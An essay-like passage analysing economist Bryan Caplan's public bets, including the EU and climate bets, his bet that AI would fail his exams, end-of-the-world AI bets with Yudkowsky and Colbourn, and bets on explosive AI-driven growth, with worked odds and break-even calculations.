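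The count also doesn't measure profit. Caplan's first nine wins earned him about $450, assuming that one person accepted his $100 bet on the bank rescue, and the Ron Paul bet contributed $1 of that. Losing to Ron Paul's supporter would have cost him $200 and losing to Cowen would have cost $1, but either loss would have ended the streak. A reader of the 2016 inventory drew a comparison with basketball, where a player who almost never misses is probably passing up good shots. Someone who makes a hundred $100 bets at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning each, expects to lose forty times but still gain $2,000, which is more than the $1,800 expected from twenty such bets with a 95% chance of winning each.

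A better test would use other people's forecasts, made before the result is known. The Metaculus question *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that he will not be mistreated* concerns his treatment by George Mason University through 2030, and 24 forecasters gave him a 75% chance of winning. With similar forecasts for all his bets, anyone could compare how many he won with how many outsiders expected him to win.

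Scoring everything a person predicts, including claims that nobody bet against, would reduce selection further. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a database that uses AI to find and score public predictions going back decades. The database ranked Tabarrok first among individuals. Caplan was more accurate but had made fewer predictions, and the ranking method favors people who have made enough predictions to reduce uncertainty about their accuracy. Tabarrok advised treating the numbers with caution because the AI sometimes seems to count remarks about current events as predictions.

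### The European Union bet

In *America Alone*, the commentator Mark Steyn cited a forecast that the European Union would collapse by 2020 and called it "a rather cautious estimate." Caplan (2008) responded that April with his bet on withdrawals, at $100 a side, which he would lose if any of the larger members officially left before January 1, 2020. Steyn, Henderson and a reader accepted. Steyn suggested raising the stake to $1,000, but Caplan said his wife would be angry if he started making thousand-dollar bets.

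In November 2016, after the British referendum, Caplan wrote that he would pay when Britain officially left "and not a minute before," and that he wanted his money if it was still a member on January 1, 2020. It was, and Caplan claimed victory that day in *I Win My EU Bet*. Britain left on January 31. If it had left in March 2019, as originally scheduled, Caplan would have lost the bet and his streak would have ended.

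Caplan won under the written terms, and he had said before the deadline how he would apply them. But the terms were a poor match for the dispute because Caplan had given Steyn an easier target than Steyn's own prediction. A collapse of the EU would almost certainly involve large countries leaving, but one could also leave while the union survived. A commenter on Bet On It blamed both men's overconfidence for the choice of terms. Steyn thought the whole union would fall apart, and Caplan was so sure it wouldn't that he bet against even a single large exit.

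If Britain had left on time, Steyn would have won $100 even though the EU had not collapsed. Caplan was right that the EU would survive, but he came within a month of losing the bet because its terms were about withdrawals. It is listed in the inventory as a win like any other.

### The climate bet

Apart from his bet on AI and economics exams, Caplan's bet on global temperatures looks worst for him. In 2014 The Economist reported that the Earth's surface had warmed by only 0.04°C per decade between 1998 and 2013, compared with 0.18°C in the 1990s. Scientists had offered several explanations. Caplan wrote on Econlib that he wasn't qualified to judge them, but distrusted explanations made after the fact. He offered to bet, at 2-to-1 odds in his favor, that the pause would last another 15 years.

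The economist Yoram Bauman gave Caplan odds of 3 to 1, staking $1,000 against Caplan's $333.33. Caplan would win if the average global land and ocean temperature for 2015–2029 was no more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014, according to US government data. Bauman also suggested a stake that doubled every year until someone gave in, but Caplan declined. Tabarrok took Caplan's side in a separate bet at 5 to 1, risking $200 to win $1,000.

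The margin was tight even by Caplan's own reasoning. The midpoints of the two periods are 15 years apart, so if warming had continued at just 0.04°C per decade, the averages would have differed by about 0.06°C and he would have narrowly lost.

Caplan declared a caveat at the start, as his oath requires: "I expect to lose this bet." He added that he would not take it at even odds. His break-even probability was 25%, so he presumably put his chances of winning between 25% and 50%. A loss would not by itself mean he had made a bad bet.

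Bauman posts yearly updates on his website, Stand-up Economist. His 2026 update puts the average for 2015–2025 at 1.01°C above the twentieth-century average. The finish line for the full 15 years is 0.68°C. For Caplan to win, the 15 yearly figures can add up to no more than 15 × 0.68 = 10.2. The first 11 already add up to 11 × 1.01 = 11.11. The last four years would therefore have to average

(10.2 − 11.11) / 4 ≈ −0.23°C.

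Bauman gives −0.25°C, a difference that rounding can explain. Either way, the next four years would have to be colder than the twentieth-century average, and about 1.25°C colder than the past 11 years. Caplan did come from behind against Quiggin. The average unemployment gap in that bet was still near zero after two years, according to Crooked Timber's *Bet with Bryan Caplan, Year 2* (2010). But that bet had eight years left, and unemployment can change far more quickly than global temperature.

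The data also count against his stated reason for betting, that climate experts know less than they think. If anything, the experts' projection was too low. Bauman notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had projected warming of 0.2°C per decade, which would have made 2015–2025 about 0.26°C warmer than 2000–2014. The actual difference was about 0.38°C.

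Caplan said in 2018 that he wouldn't start fretting until 2025 or so. Bauman treated the bet as open in a 2026 update and mentioned no concession. The contract runs through 2029, so Caplan is entitled to wait, and until then his tally leaves out an almost certain loss. One commenter on Bet On It thought the result was already clear enough that Caplan should concede. The commenter objected less to the wrong forecast than to Caplan's attitude, complaining that Caplan had said he was right in spirit. Caplan would break his oath if he said that after losing.

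## What happened when Caplan bet on AI?

In December 2022, many of Caplan's friends were excited about OpenAI's new chatbot, ChatGPT. Tabarrok told him it could already outperform most of their economics students. Caplan predicted it would earn a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans without understanding them. He then gave it his latest midterm in labor economics, and it did worse than he expected. *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* reports that it scored 31 out of 100, on a scale where 60 was enough for an A.

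The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Caplan to someone who sees a horse play chess and complains that it wins only three games in ten. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, made a similar point. He wrote that ten years earlier, computers usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an economics question, let alone a correct one, and he challenged Caplan to a bet.

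### The exam bet

In *AI Bet!*, published in January 2023, Caplan explained why he accepted the bet. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. But this base rate was a poor fit for the bet. Barnett was betting only that an AI could do well on undergraduate exams, which it could do even if it fell far short of its promoters' claims.

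By January 30, 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan grades its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A- on at least five of the six. Each man bet $500, and Barnett paid his upfront. If Barnett wins, Caplan owes him $500 and presumably must also return the $500 Barnett prepaid, since otherwise Barnett would only break even.

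Caplan writes the exams, grades them and holds the money, so Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, or another economist both men accept, if he thinks an exam or its grading was unfair. The referee can replace the exam with an older one, though the terms don't mention changing a grade. If the referee excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his $500 back.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett tried to copy Caplan's strict grading and gave the model 66 on the same exam. Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's blog, also gave GPT-4 the exam and sent Caplan the answers. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave them 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. On a question about why a selfish person would stay in school, the model answered "true" in Barnett's run and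 "false" in Gray's, so luck could matter when the AI gets only one try.

Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an even mix means that each exam is a coin toss, the chance of at least five As in six exams is

(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%.

That suggests he originally thought he had a nearly 90% chance of winning, or somewhat less if an AI that does well on one of his exams tends to do well on the others. After GPT-4's result, he put his chance at 10–15%.

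Caplan had published the exam with his suggested answers, so he first suspected that GPT-4 had seen them in training. Friends assured him that it hadn't. To make sure, he gave GPT-4 a midterm from a class he had never taught. Caplan (2023), in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, reported that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. He wrote, "This is the real deal," and compared himself to Doubting Thomas.

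Some readers complained that the exam really tested agreement with Caplan. He took five points off an answer about universal basic income experiments, partly because GPT-4 had missed what he called their real point, which was to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. The complaint is reasonable, but strict grading helps Caplan win the bet, and he still gave GPT-4 the top score. That score is better evidence of his honesty than anything he could have said about his grading.

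Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, got a very different result that same week. In *ChatGPT fails economics* (Landsburg, 2023), he reported that ChatGPT had failed his exam. Several commenters told him to try GPT-4, and the next day, in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (Landsburg, 2023), he reported that it had scored 4 out of 90, compared with zero for the older model.

In one question, Landsburg described a monopolist who sells apples and a competitive industry that sells pears at the same price. He asked which fruit a shopper should buy if he likes both equally and cares about the good of society. GPT-4 got the textbook facts about monopoly right but wrongly chose the pear because competitive markets are efficient. Landsburg's answer was the apple. A monopolist charges more than it costs to produce another apple, while the price of a pear equals the cost of producing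 another one, so the apple must be cheaper to produce.

It had similar trouble on Caplan's labor exam. It got full marks on both questions about what a particular author had argued, including one on Landsburg's views on immigration. But it scored only 3 out of 10 on whether licensing car mechanics would raise their wages, which required basic supply and demand. It averaged 5.25 on the four true-or-false questions that didn't ask about an author. If it had done only that well on the two author questions, its total would have been 63.5, still an A. Caplan also gave more partial credit than Landsburg, who gave no points for a correct profit calculation because students should have learned it before taking his course. Barnett's bet would have looked much worse in 2023 if it had been on Landsburg's exams.

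### Did Caplan concede?

In the post about GPT-4's first A, Caplan admitted that he had misjudged AI, writing "Base rates have clearly failed me," but he said in the next sentence that he was "not conceding the bet." He still hoped to win by luck, and he noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay.

In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), the interviewer told Caplan that an AI had earned As on five of his six exams. GPT-4 had earned As on only two, both in informal trials. Caplan didn't correct the interviewer, but he called losing "a reasonable forecast" and said he was hoping to get lucky. In July he wrote that Barnett seemed likely to beat him.

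Web and news searches up to December 2026 found no later concession or payment, and no report that an AI has taken the six exams. They could easily have missed a private payment or an edit to Caplan's spreadsheet. The median answer from 34 forecasters to Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was January 2025, which seems to have passed without an announcement.

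The Bettor's Oath requires Caplan to admit defeat when he loses, and he hasn't formally lost yet. In 2023 he also had a financial reason to wait. Conceding would have cost him $500, while waiting gave him a 10–15% chance of winning, which reduced his expected loss to between $350 and $400.

The mathematician Daniel Litt was quicker to concede. In March 2025 he bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at 3-to-1 odds, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced significant new results on long-standing mathematical problems. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt said that no AI had yet met the condition but that he expected one to very soon.

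An AI that can do new mathematics should have little trouble with an undergraduate economics midterm, so Caplan's chance of winning is probably well below the 10–15% he gave in 2023. He is entitled to wait for the formal test, but the chance of winning is no longer much of a reason to wait.

### Paying the pessimist first

Caplan has also bet that AI won't wipe out humanity. His opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that it might. Yudkowsky couldn't collect on an ordinary bet if he were right, because everyone would be dead, so Caplan paid him $100 up front when they made the bet in January 2017. If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth."

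For nine years nobody else accepted such a bet. Then in April 2026 Greg Colbourn, whose name Caplan spells Colburn, took $250 in return for a promise to repay $500, also adjusted for inflation and due on the same day. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, said these were the same terms, but his money now had less than four years to double instead of thirteen. The real returns, meaning the yearly returns after inflation, are

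- Yudkowsky: 2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5% a year
- Colbourn: 2^(1/3.7) − 1 ≈ 21% a year

Caplan thought Colbourn's bet was a much better deal for him. He added that pessimists should think the opposite, because AI had advanced faster than most people expected in 2017.

How pessimistic must someone be to accept? Suppose he gives extinction before 2030 a probability p and values a dollar in 2030, after inflation, as much as a dollar today. For every dollar he receives, he expects to repay 2(1 − p) dollars, so his expected gain is

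1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is positive only if p is above 50%. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction can be very worried and still sensibly refuse the bet. But someone who badly needs cash might accept it even if he thinks extinction is unlikely.

Scott Sumner, commenting on the Yudkowsky bet, asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. This makes it hard to infer beliefs from the bet. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a real interest rate below 21% should do that instead of taking Colbourn's terms, no matter how certain he is of doom. The chance of extinction also matters little to Caplan if he would otherwise have saved the money, because his savings would be worthless too if everyone died. Caplan himself described the Yudkowsky bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below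 5.5%.

Caplan also needs the other side to pay. If he could earn 2% a year after inflation elsewhere, his $250 would grow to about $269 by 2030. Assuming humanity survives, he comes out ahead on average if Colbourn has more than a 54% chance of repaying the $500. For Yudkowsky, the figure is 65%. One commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the biggest question was whether both men would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his belief in the danger. Someone who expects the world to end has less reason to save for a debt due afterward.

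Yudkowsky asked for the bet partly as a joke. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning, and he hoped to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance," so its amount and odds are not good evidence of how likely he thought extinction was.

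In his post about Colbourn, Caplan complained that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy his final years. He thought they obviously would if they took their own views seriously. That is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain that everyone will die soon, but it is much weaker against someone who thinks the chance is 20%, because by his own estimate he would have an 80% chance of living with the debt.

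Cowen had made a similar challenge, asking people worried about AI for predictions that investors could use. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that the advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic about the market. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommended options that pay off if the stock market rises quickly. They expect AI to become transformative and think there is some chance that it will kill everyone. Only the first belief helps an investor make money. This explains why worried people might invest in AI, but not why someone who is almost sure of extinction would save for retirement.

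### Betting on explosive growth

GPT-4 changed Caplan's view of what AI could do much more than his view of how quickly it would change the economy. He told The Guardian that he had expected AI to have very little economic effect, so the effect could be ten times larger and still not be huge. He argued that new technologies usually take decades to spread.

In July 2023 Caplan made a second bet with Barnett, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Caplan agreed to pay if real gross world product, the total output of the world economy after inflation, rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. He risks $2,000 to win $500, so he needs an 80% chance of winning to break even. The bettors scale both amounts by the growth of an S&P 500 stock index fund, because $2,000 might be trivial in 2043 if Barnett is right.

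Barnett argued that companies can copy AI workers far faster than people can raise children, so the workforce could grow very quickly. Caplan replied that shortages and regulation would get in the way. He asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when it takes a decade to get building permits. But Barnett needs growth of only 30% to win the bet. Caplan may have misread 130% of the old peak as growth of 130%, a slip like the one in his first unemployment offer.

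Caplan also bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thinks AI will transform the economy but isn't sure whether the result will be good or bad, so the bet covers both growth and disaster. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan will pay him $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or no more than half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Both amounts rise with inflation. Karnofsky breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 1,000 / 6,000, or one in six.

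Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year, it would reach only about 1.8 times its starting level. Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost in every previous 20-year period in history. But he doesn't have to show that AI caused the change, so a nuclear war that halved world output would also win him the bet.

Caplan is the judge, and he wrote that Karnofsky's trust humbled him. Unlike Barnett, Karnofsky cannot appeal, and the backup judges take over only if someone dies or becomes incapacitated. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output crossed either threshold, a lower standard than finding it likely. Caplan must also count production that official statistics miss, such as goods that AI systems make in space for their own purposes. The loser must pay and concede publicly within three months of a clear result, a rule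 missing from the published exam terms.

Other people have started to publish detailed bets on AI and growth. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll negotiated one on the social network X, and Moll's website hosts the full terms as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000 that US economic output per person would jump by at least 15% before 2034. Three other people joined, including Andrew Ho, who risked $200,000. This brought the total to $60,000 on fast growth and $240,000 against it.

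| Bet | What the side predicting big change needs | Deadline | It risks | It stands to win | Its break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett against Caplan | World output rises more than 30% above its old peak in a year | Start of 2043 | $500 | $2,000 | 20% |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half | End of 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 16.7% |
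| MacAskill against Moll | US output per person is 15% above its peak of at least a year earlier | End of 2033 | $10,000 | $40,000 | 20% |

MacAskill and Moll settled several possible disputes in advance. They named the exact government data series and excluded rebounds from recessions by measuring growth from the previous peak. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If the first figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions can't reopen the bet. If the government abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide, though they haven't yet chosen one.

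The document also links to the posts where they negotiated, so readers can see which terms each man proposed. If MacAskill wins, Moll won't pay him but will give $40,000 to a charity of Moll's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks, so MacAskill's willingness to bet depends partly on how much he values that donation. Nobody has put money in escrow, and the bettors are relying on one another's reputations for payment.
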